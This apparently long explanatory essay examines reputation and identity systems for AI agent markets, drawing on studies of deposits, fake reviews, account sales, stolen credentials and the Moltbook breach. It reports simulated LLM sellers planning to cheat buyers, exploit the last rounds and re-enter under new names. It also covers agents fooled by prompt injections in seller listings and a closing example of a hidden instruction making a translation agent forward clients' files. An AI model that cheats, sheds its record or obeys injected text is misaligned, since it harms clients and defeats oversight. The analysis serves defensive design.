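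Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents put less effort into quality as the required stake rises, because each extra customer ties up more money and so brings in less profit. They recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating, and suggest paying interest on it. If tying up money is expensive enough (a > 1 − β), a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, though under the paper's assumptions it never leads an honest agent to cheat in the slow-moving case. Gatta and colleagues chose all of these values to illustrate the theory and did not estimate any of them from a real market.

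### Whose incentive is it?

These equations assume that a single party makes the decision, keeps the profit and bears the loss. For most AI agents that party is the operator, who owns M's wallet and can register N. A model that needs a good score to finish its task also has a reason to protect that score, but may for the same reason abandon a bad one.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told the sellers to maximise profit over ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a poor product as a good one made a profit of $6 instead of $4. Buyers discovered the quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down.

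The researchers questioned the sellers before they acted. Every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. In 63% of cases, sellers showed an intention to shed a bad record by re-entering under a new identity, and some did. Nobody had suggested this to them, but their instructions named profit as the sole objective. The result is therefore evidence of what GPT-4o works out on an operator's behalf, and doesn't show that the model itself cares about its reputation.

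In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of good quality with $8 in escrow. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the $8 if it was false, turning the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. False sales fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues calculate that cheating stops paying once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

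These results are decent evidence for deposits, though there were only five runs of each version. The escrow also made little difference when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. The results are poor evidence against reputation, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Without escrow, sellers who cared only about profit would have cheated every time. GPT-4o cheated in 13% of sales, so something other than the payoffs limited its cheating.

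### Do models behave better when others can see their record?

That restraint may not last as models improve. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models included GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. With no record of past behaviour, the newer models cheated almost every time, while GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

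The researchers scored the results on a scale from 0%, if everybody cheats, to 100%, if everybody cooperates.

| What the players had | Average result |
|---|---|
| No history and no agreements | 7% |
| New partners each round, with each partner's last three rounds visible | 32% |
| The same, plus how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| The same partner in every round | 59% |
| A mediator that could play on their behalf | 70% |
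| Binding contracts to pay one another | 80% |

Visible records helped, but less than anything else the researchers tried, and adding more history made them less effective. In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation.

The models almost always cheated partners who had cheated in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. This is the opposite of treating newcomers worse until they build a record, and a new name would be an advantage in a market full of buyers who behaved this way. However, all the players started together, so only first-round partners had no history. The models may simply have been more cooperative at the start of the game.

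*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had more success with written comments. In its main game, one player can give up an amount c to give another a benefit b, and no pair meets twice. Helping can make sense for a selfish player only if the game has no known end, others hear what each player did, and players value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. If help costs $1 and is worth $5, they must value the next round at least 20% as much. Each player who received or was refused help could post a public message in one of five tones of approval or disapproval. Across eight models, these messages increased cooperation, and the groups gradually shut out persistent cheats. Simple good-or-bad labels couldn't fully replace the messages.

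Zhu and colleagues also found that models built for extended reasoning cooperated only when a reputation made it worthwhile. Ordinary chat models often helped even when they gained nothing by it; GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time without any messages. If this pattern holds, better models will respond more reliably to a well-designed reputation system, but will also be quicker to exploit a free change of name.

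*SODE* (2026) found that models cooperated more with opponents who had high reputation scores, and that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scores. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found more cooperation with reputable partners, as well as with partners who displayed positive emotions. A whitewashed agent starts without a good record, but it can easily display positive emotions from its first day.

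### The price of another name

Many websites try to limit new accounts by texting a code to the applicant's phone. Online sellers will receive the code on their own numbers and pass it on for a small fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science* from December 2025, introduced an index of these fees, which the University of Cambridge publishes as the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. It tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms.

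Buying a verification for a Facebook or Shopify account cost 8 cents on average, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). X and Instagram cost 10 cents, TikTok and LinkedIn 11, and Amazon 12. WhatsApp and Telegram cost more because their users can see one another's phone numbers. Verifications were cheap in the United States, Britain and Russia, and expensive in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and their buyers have to show photo ID.

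At the Amazon price, 1,000 new accounts cost $120. If M could get back into business for just 12 cents and had no stake to lose, cheating would be worthwhile above 27 cents of business under the one-period formula. A phone check alone therefore deters almost nobody. Any further deterrence comes from the time and money it takes to win customers with a new account, which the index doesn't measure.

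Of the obstacles to starting again under a new identity, a deposit is the easiest to match to the risk. An honest operator gets it back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, while a cheat forfeits it. The deposit has to grow with the value of the operator's unfinished jobs. If a single $100 deposit covers any number of jobs, a cheat can accept fifty prepaid orders of $40 and disappear with $2,000. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits because a fee doesn't require anyone to judge whether a player misbehaved.

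Account age is harder to get at short notice but easy to prepare in advance. An operator can register a thousand accounts in January and use them all in December, or buy old accounts from someone who did this. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security firm's survey of account sellers, found wholesale TikTok accounts that came with 1,000 followers. Waiting periods also impose the kind of dues that Friedman and Resnick considered most wasteful, because honest newcomers lose business and nobody gains from it.

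Checking that an operator is a registered business protects clients better, since a cheated client then has somebody to sue. But it also keeps out hobbyists and people in places where registering a company is slow, and a business that passes the check can still transfer its trusted account to someone else. DomainTools found sellers offering "agency" accounts for Google Ads, which they promoted as having higher trust, for between 5 pounds and 300 euros.

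Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an applicant is a human who hasn't registered before. It puts Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier into practice. A provider might scan the applicant's iris, check a passport, or have all applicants attend meetings held at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. The last method is a human version of the simultaneous tests that Douceur thought impractical for computers.

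Identity checks can greatly reduce privacy if the provider keeps the evidence. South Korea once made large websites verify the identity of everyone who posted. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. By then, comments had declined, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious ones had fallen much. Blind signatures can prevent much of the privacy loss, but they can't stop people from selling the credentials they receive. Sellers advertised some of the TikTok accounts that DomainTools found as having already passed China's real-name check.

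### One person, many agents

Even if nobody sold a credential, proof of personhood would limit the number of people in a market but not the number of agents. M's operator could obtain one genuine credential and attach it to 1,000 agents, each of which could prove that a real person operates it. The operator would have 1,000 votes if the registry counted each agent's ratings separately, and 1,000 fresh starts if it gave each agent a newcomer's score.

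Allowing only one agent per person would prevent this, but it would also get in the way of ordinary business. The furniture maker may want one agent to buy timber, another to book lorries and a third to answer customers, and many owners on Moltbook ran several agents. The registry can instead let people run as many agents as they like, but count all ratings from one operator's agents as a single opinion. The operator's new agents would also share one allowance of trust, and proven theft by any of them would reduce it for the rest.

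To apply such a cap, the registry has to link agents run by the same operator, but it doesn't need the operator's name. A credential could give its holder one fixed pseudonym in each market, different from the holder's pseudonyms in other markets.

A cap of one vote is crude, since a company that has bought 5,000 translations knows more about translators than a person who has bought two. The registry could let influence grow slowly with experience, for example with the square root of the money an operator has spent. An operator who had spent $10,000 would get a weight of 100. But if the operator could divide that spending among 100 credentials, each would have a weight of 10, for a total of 1,000. Rules that favour small participants in this way also reward anyone who can pose as many of them, so they need stronger identity checks than a rule that weights votes in proportion to spending.

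If each of a firm's 500 employees lends it a credential, a limit of one vote per person gives the firm 500 votes, so the registry would have to group the firm's agents under the firm. The registry also can't easily detect strangers who rent out their credentials. If people would do so for $20 each, 1,000 votes would cost $20,000, compared with $120 for 1,000 phone codes. That price is probably high enough to protect a rating used to award a $40 translation job, but not one used to award a contract worth millions.

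## Bought and inflated ratings in online marketplaces

Whether anyone would pay $20,000 for votes depends on how much a good record earns. Economists have measured this in marketplaces where people trade with each other, and have also studied how ratings there become unreliable.

### What an established name earns

A seller with a high score may get better prices because of the score, but also because of better photographs, quicker replies or better goods. To isolate the effect of the score, for *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with a dealer in vintage postcards whose eBay account had a net score above 2,000. The dealer made up 200 matched pairs of lots, such as two similar batches of Valentine cards. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under the established name and the other under one of seven new names the dealer had opened.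 The two lots had the same starting price and went on sale two weeks apart, and the new names used different page designs so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

The researchers discarded two pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the remaining pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may also have come from previous customers. Counted lot by lot, people who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of bidders under the established name but only 11% under the new names.

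The premium is a real-life example of the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. The new names collected up to 17 good reports each during the experiment, but these had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

The researchers then posed as buyers and gave three of the new names one or two bad reports. In 35 further pairs, the names with bad reports sold 40% of their lots and the names without them sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues' best guess is that buyers looked only at the net score on the listing and never opened the detailed record. Yet buyers had good reason to care about bad reports. In eBay's records for sellers with 5 to 20 good reports, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller already had one neutral or bad report, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none.

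### Why honest buyers leave misleading ratings

When buyer and seller rate each other, a buyer who complains may get a complaint in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) drew on feedback patterns from eBay and other platforms and tested remedies in the laboratory. The researchers found that changing how buyers and sellers exchanged feedback could make records more accurate and trade more efficient. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. The economist Maryam Saeedi found that the marketplace's overall quality improved once sellers could no longer retaliate.

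Many dissatisfied buyers leave no feedback. The median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%, so the percentage hardly distinguished good sellers from bad ones. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) therefore divided the number of good reports by the number of all sales, so that each sale without feedback lowers the seller's score. Suppose services A and M each have 99 good reports and one bad one, but A earned them in 110 sales and M in 180. Both have 99% positive feedback, but by the new measure A scores 90% and M scores 55%.

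Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search ranking so that some buyers saw more sellers who scored well on it. According to Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles*, these buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than a control group. This also matters to honest sellers, because a buyer may blame the whole platform for one bad purchase and leave.

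Limiting retaliation and getting most users to leave ratings isn't enough to keep ratings informative. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market that did both. To limit retaliation, the market revealed the ratings that employers and workers gave each other only after both had filed or 14 days had passed, and 82% of employers left a rating. Yet workers' average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

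To check whether ratings rose because workers improved, the researchers compared the stars with employers' written reviews. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text. Using this model, they estimated that lower standards accounted for more than half of the rise in ratings.

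For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which it showed to nobody. Private ratings fell during this time, while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave a public rating of four stars or more.

The platform then began showing future employers an average of each worker's private ratings, released in batches so that workers generally couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings started to climb immediately, though the tone of written comments changed little. Employers apparently didn't want to damage workers' prospects. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, because the batching hid who had given each rating. Filippas and colleagues argue that employers' reluctance grows as ratings rise, because a three-star rating does more harm once most workers have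 five stars.

### Buying five stars on Amazon

Some Amazon sellers buy five-star reviews from people they recruit in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups. On a typical day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, with an average of 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a full refund. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash commission, which averaged about $6. Amazon labels the review a "verified purchase" because the recruit bought the product.

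A seller who buys a fake review on Amazon refunds the reviewer the product's price, sales tax and PayPal's fee, and receives the price minus commission from Amazon. If the product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the review costs the seller that $15 plus about $4.40 in tax, fees and commission. An ordinary sale earns $8 after an 8% commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, fake reviews are therefore most profitable for the product that is cheapest to make, which may well be the worst one.

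Sherry He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Few of the products were new or failing. When the researchers first saw a seller recruiting, the median product had been on Amazon for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above the 4.2 of competing products.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The gain in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks. When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews grew. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new reviews had one star two months after recruiting ended. This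 is evidence against some economists' theory that sellers of good new products use fake reviews to win their first customers and then keep them on merit.

The products' gains in Amazon's search results lasted longer, largely holding for two months after the buying stopped. Honest reviewers may not correct this advantage. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) explains that even unbiased ratings can add up to a distorted picture if the platform's ranking determines which products get attention.

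Many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time, so the rise in sales might have had other causes. Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in March 2020 helped to settle this. The sellers of 74 of the products had started recruiting reviewers around then, so the reviews they paid for didn't last. These products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, while that of the others improved by about 16%.

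Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study. It took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The deleted reviews were longer than the others and had more photos. 98% of them were verified purchases, compared with 96% of the rest, so shoppers who took these features as signs of honesty would have been misled.

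Connections between reviewers are harder to disguise. In the Nautilus interview *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, one of the researchers described a later study that used these connections. Sellers who buy reviews have to recruit from a fairly small pool, so the same reviewers turn up on many of these sellers' products. The researchers could use this pattern to identify those products with high accuracy.

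### AI agents as buyers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors from agents that represent businesses. In one experiment, the researchers added false claims or prompt injections to some businesses' descriptions. The false claims included a listing in the Michelin guide, 50,000 satisfied customers, an invented review and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants.

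Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the most aggressive prompt injection had some success with Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool. Prompt injections often diverted all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business, and the two open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. All the models tested are at least a year old, and the stronger ones did better, so crude boasts may not work on today's best models.

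However, those boasts were in the seller's own description, where a sensible buyer expects exaggeration. A buyer has less reason to doubt a rating that the marketplace displays. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes ABxLab, a test that changed the ratings, prices and order of products. These changes caused large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. An agent that pays close attention to ratings will do well if they are honest, but is easily fooled by anyone who can fake them.

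Popularity figures can be inflated too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites evidence that labels such as "best-selling" influence models' choices. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated such inflation on the market for OpenClaw skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add to what the open-source AI agent can do. He uploaded a harmless test skill and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, and developers in seven countries installed it.

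Agents may also fail to prefer good evidence to bad. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of pairs of software tools and chose one from each pair. They gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise such as "world-class". When praise appeared beside a written limit on what a tool could handle, it made the models more likely to choose tools that couldn't do the job. Larger models might read more carefully, but small ones are cheap, which gives operators a reason to use them for routine purchases.

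Sellers' agents learn to take advantage of this without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents competed for buyers by rewriting the descriptions of real software tools. With every model tested as a seller, the claims grew beyond what the tools could deliver. With one model, the exaggeration went so far that buyers chose by position in the list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes a similar result for web pages written to influence AI search assistants. One seller can gain by promoting its own products and discrediting its rivals', but as more sellers do it, the assistants recommend everyone's products less often.

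A buyer who doesn't compare sellers gives them little reason to care about their ratings. In *Magentic Marketplace*, every model accepted the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims, took the first offer every time in some of the tests. A business in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its work.

The evidence on list position is less consistent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* reports a benchmark called ACES, in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. In *Magentic Marketplace*, however, the stronger models showed almost no preference among three identical businesses in the search results. The number of options and the layout of the page may explain the difference.

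### Which lessons carry over to agents

Missing feedback should be the easiest problem to fix, since agents can report automatically. If a payment record shows how many jobs a service has done, the registry can use Nosko and Tadelis's measure to detect missing reports. An agent can also read a seller's whole history before buying, which eBay's postcard buyers seem not to have done. But automatic reports and full histories don't help if agents can't tell good work from bad, for example when they buy a translation.

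Operators might want their agents to give generous ratings because they want to avoid awkward conversations, even though the agents themselves have none to avoid. For example, a furniture maker that depends on one supplier could tell its agent to rate that supplier generously. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an agent might give a poor translation a high rating because its user seemed pleased.

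Ratings could also drift when operators upgrade the reviewing agents to a more lenient model. A registry can have the old and new models rate the same sample of translations and adjust for the difference. The labour platform couldn't make this correction because it had no way to have its 2008 employers rate jobs done in 2015.

Agents can also copy one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that agents revise their choices when they are unsure and their peers seem confident. A registry could reduce this by hiding a job's earlier ratings from an agent until it submits its own, much as the labour platform hid each side's rating from the other.

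Agent reputation systems are clearly more vulnerable to fake ratings than online marketplaces are. The fake Amazon review in the example cost about $19, roughly 7,000 times the median fee for a rating on Base. An Amazon seller also has to find people willing to write fake reviews. Because these people are scarce, they get reused, which makes fake reviews much easier to detect from the network of reviewers. An operator who can create a new reviewer for every rating doesn't have to reuse any, as the single-use addresses on Base showed.

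A hundred-day delay also does more damage in a market where a job takes a minute. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, ratings took time to appear, and in 43% of cases the sellers showed an intention to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers could see any ratings. A registry could leave new ratings out of the score until it has screened them, but honest newcomers would then wait longer for their first customers.

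Even honest ratings from agents may contain less information than their number suggests, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes when they rate, just as they do when they vouch. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, 1,000 reviewers count as 1,000 independent ones. If r is 0.2, they count as about five, and adding more reviewers can't raise the total above five. Nobody has measured r for agents that rate each other's work, and people share some prejudices too. A registry could lower r by asking for ratings from agents that run on different models, but this wouldn't remove errors that all the models share. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace*, for example, favored the first offer.

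## When a rated identity is sold or stolen

Whoever buys or steals service A's identity also gets its record of 38 good reports out of 40. Purchasing agents will keep choosing A until clients have reported enough bad jobs or somebody announces the change, and the new controller can exploit the old record until then.

Sales need gentler treatment than thefts, because an operator who can sell a good record has a reason to build one.

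### What a good name is worth

An operator who is about to close has little to fear from bad ratings. The economist Steven Tadelis showed that a market for names can help with this problem. His *What's in a Name?* (1999) modelled firms whose only asset is a name, and *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001) added a choice about how hard to work. In the simplest version of the second model, operators work for at most two periods and then retire. Clients pay in advance and can see a name's past results, but not who owns it. Anyone can drop a name for free.

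Suppose half of all translation operators are conscientious and deliver a good translation 80% of the time. The other half could do as well with some effort, but assume for now that they make none and always fail. A good translation is worth $100 to a client, and competition makes clients pay a translation's expected value.

If names can't be sold, only conscientious operators have names with a good job on record, so clients pay them $80. Operators whose first job failed take new names, and clients can't tell them from newcomers, so they pay $30 to anyone with a new name. The second column shows what happens if retiring operators can sell their names and careless newcomers buy them as often as conscientious ones do.

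| | Nobody can sell a name | Retiring operators can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay a name with one good job | $80 | $60 |
| Clients pay a new name | $30 | $27 |
| A good job gains an operator with a period left | $50 | $33 |
| A good job gains a retiring operator | $0 | $33 |

A name with a good record sells for $33, the extra income it will bring its buyer. A retiring operator therefore has as much reason to do its last job well as a younger operator has to do its first. But the younger operator gains less than before, because careless operators now own a quarter of the names with good records, and clients pay less to anyone who has one. If some careless operators start making an effort, a good record becomes weaker evidence that an operator is conscientious, and the premium it earns shrinks further.

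This market depends on clients not noticing the sale. If clients could see that a newcomer had bought its name, they would pay it no more than any other newcomer, so nobody would want to buy a name. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* concludes that the trade can then collapse and retiring operators can lose their reason to work. Tadelis also found that the market can't keep careless operators out. If only conscientious operators bought good names, clients would trust those names completely. Careless operators would then be very eager to buy them, because they can't easily earn a good record themselves.

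Other economists are less favourable to the trade. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, also found that it reduces the premium good performance earns while the owner is still in business. In their model, all owners who prefer money now to money later end up worse off, and banning sales benefits society when entering the market is expensive. Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names did not improve results in several simple economies and could make them worse.

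### A visible sale and a dishonest buyer

*Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) showed that a good name can keep its value even if clients see it being sold. Its example is German doctors, who sell their practices when they retire. One guide for doctors estimated that 30% of privately insured patients, the most profitable kind, leave after a sale, yet practices with many such patients still sell for more. In the model, patients learn after one treatment whether the new doctor is any good. Good doctors bid more for the best practices because they would keep the profitable patients, whom a bad doctor would soon lose. Patients are therefore right to stay after a sale.

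This works if the worst buyer is incompetent, but not if the buyer is a fraudster, who doesn't need clients to come back. In the earlier example based on Gatta and colleagues' model, an honest service earned 5 cents in fees on each dollar of business, and a thief could take 50 cents. Say service A attracts $1,000 of business per period. If a dollar next period is worth 80 cents today, A's fees are worth at most $250 to an honest buyer, so a fraudster who could steal $500 at once would outbid any honest buyer. If next period's dollar is worth 95 cents, an honest buyer can pay up to $1,000 and should win. Fraudsters are therefore most likely to buy names in markets with thin margins and large prepayments.

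### How an ERC-8004 identity changes hands

Quicknode's developer guide *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains that each entry on the Ethereum register involves two addresses. The owner's address controls the identity's token and can transfer it. The running agent uses the second address, called the agent's wallet, to sign messages and receive payments. When the token moves to a new owner, the contract erases the wallet entry, and the buyer has to register a wallet and prove control of it with a signature. This stops clients from paying the previous operator by mistake. The ratings stay with the identity, and the buyer can link it to a new registration file with a different description and web addresses.

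The ledger records the transfer, the new wallet and every address the registration file has had, so a client who checks it will see the sale. But the contract's summary function returns only the number of ratings and their mean, and a purchasing agent that calls only that function won't find out. Quicknode suggests that clients store a fingerprint of the registration file they trusted, so they can compare it with the current file before sending more work.

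A transfer is also a poor warning on its own, because the same party may still be running the agent. The account associated with Nookplot passed on 6,909 identities, apparently to its own users. Xiong and colleagues found another platform's account that had transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses. Brickken, a company that registers agents for its customers, owns the tokens by default until the customers ask for them.

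Control of an agent can also change without a transfer of the agent's token. Under *ERC-8217*, a draft Ethereum standard, an owner can bind an agent to another token, such as a digital artwork. Whoever buys that other token gets control of the agent, even if the agent's own ownership record doesn't change. Someone could also buy the company that owns the agent's token.

Sales also differ in what the buyer receives. Another token standard, published by Ethereum, is designed to transfer an agent's model, memory and character in encrypted form and let others verify the transfer. The old ratings would be more relevant after such a sale than after the sale of an identity number alone, at least until the buyer changed the agent.

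### Browser extensions under new owners

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser. The browser installs updates automatically, so a new owner can send new code to every existing user without persuading anyone to choose the extension again.

In 2014 the developer Amit Agarwal revealed that he had sold his extension Add to Feedly, which had about 30,000 users, for a four-figure sum, or at most 33 cents per user. The buyer released an update that inserted advertising into web pages. In 2020 the developer of two popular ad blockers, Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, sold them to buyers who added code that collected users' data. The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, changed owners in June 2020. A later version could run code from an outside server, and in February 2021 Google disabled the extension for containing malware.

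A purchasing agent that keeps a list of approved suppliers is in much the same position as these users. It checked A once, and unless it checks again, it will send next month's contracts to whoever owns A by then.

### Should a register forbid sales?

A register could issue non-transferable tokens, which blockchain developers call soulbound tokens. According to Quicknode, ERC-8004 doesn't use them because some transfers are legitimate, such as when one team hands an agent to another or a company acquires the business that runs it. A ban on transfers would also prevent Brickken's customers from taking their agents' identities with them.

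Owners could easily get round a ban by selling the key that controls the token. The ledger would then show no transfer, so clients would lose even the imperfect warning they have now. The seller may keep a copy of the key, however, and could use it to take the identity back. This risk should lower the price, but DomainTools found a market in aged and verified accounts, which suggests that some buyers will accept such risks.

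Allowing transfers and having scorers account for them seems better. But if scorers severely punish every visible transfer, even honest sellers will have a reason to hand over keys in secret. A registry could make secrecy riskier by cancelling the whole record of any identity sold in secret, while letting an openly sold identity keep part of its record.

### Stolen credentials

A thief can steal the credential, exploit a flaw in the platform that manages the accounts, or hide instructions in something the agent reads. The best evidence on stolen credentials comes from software developers, many of whom publish on npm, a registry of reusable code packages. Other people's programs often install new versions automatically, so a package maintainer's account has a reputation worth stealing.

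In September 2025, a fake security email tricked Josh Junon, who maintained several popular packages, into giving up access to his npm account. The thief published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Developers noticed within hours, and the thief seems to have made very little money.

In the ChainDrop attack of August 2026, attackers took over GitHub accounts behind popular packages such as Keyv and Cacheable and used them to distribute software that steals information (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gave a lower count of just over 400 packages. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, traced what was probably the same attack to a single compromised account, from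 which malware that steals credentials spread to hundreds of packages. Stolen credentials can give attackers more accounts to publish from.

A compromised package can still carry valid proof of where it came from, because the proof identifies the process that released the package but not who controlled that process. Under a system called trusted publishing, npm can verify that a new version came out of a project's own automated release process. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September on a compromised package that carried valid proof of this kind.

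Attackers also abused the release process of Ethersphere, a blockchain software project, as reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). The malicious versions, released in November, installed backdoors and stole the keys to digital wallets. An agent's identity on the Ethereum register depends on keys of this kind, so a developer who installed a malicious version could lose both the agent's wallet and its reputation.

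A stolen record is far more useful to an attacker than a new one. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes how researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of recorded download exposure. The average compromised package therefore had at least 1,300 times the exposure of the average package that was malicious from the start. Many of these downloads may have harmed nobody, so exposure is not a measure of damage.

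### Trust earned in order to abuse it

The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, relied on an account that had earned trust rather than a stolen one. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the project around the end of 2021. In 2022, several accounts that were probably Sybils complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its tired maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and kept doing real work. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logging in to his test machine took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test editions of Linux systems.

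Neither a warning about changes of control nor replacing the keys would have helped here, since the same party apparently controlled the account throughout. The attack took more than two years, while whoever phished Josh Junon needed one email. But the time required may be less of an obstacle with AI agents, because an operator could have them do useful work on hundreds of projects at once and wait to see which projects hand over control. The protection against such an attacker is to limit what any one trusted party can do alone, for example by having a second maintainer approve each release.

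### Moltbook: every account at once

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and earn points called karma. Its founder said AI wrote all of its code. On 31 January 2026, within days of the site becoming popular, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to its database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is harmless if the database checks which records each visitor is allowed to see, but Moltbook had not set up that check.

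Anyone with the key could read about 4.75 million records, including access tokens for all 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained passwords for other companies' services. An outsider could use the tokens to post and send messages as any agent, including those with the most karma. The database also held the codes that people used to claim ownership of their agents.

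According to the same records, the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it couldn't tell an agent from a person running a simple script. Anyone could therefore inflate the number of agents without breaking in, and an intruder could have taken over all the existing accounts and used them as a bot farm.

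Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC and sent the details 18 minutes later. By 23:29 the site had closed access to the tokens, and by 00:13 it had secured the private messages and votes. The researchers then found that outsiders could still change any post, and proved it by editing one. The maintainer blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00, just over three hours after first contact. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had demonstrated the inflated download count on an OpenClaw skill days earlier, found the same vulnerability independently.

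Wiz reported no criminal use of the data. But because outsiders could change records, Wiz questioned whether anyone could rely on the posts, votes and karma from before the fix. Investigators can check a single stolen account against the site's other records, which are still reliable, but a security flaw in the platform puts every record in doubt. An agent could also have picked up harmful instructions from any post it read.

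### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting commands in a web page, an email or a document. Suppose a client sends translation service A a Polish contract that contains an instruction to forward its other clients' files to a certain address. If A follows the instruction, the attacker has redirected it without needing its key. A's signature is still valid, its weights and registration are unchanged, and it may translate the rest of the contract well and earn another good report.

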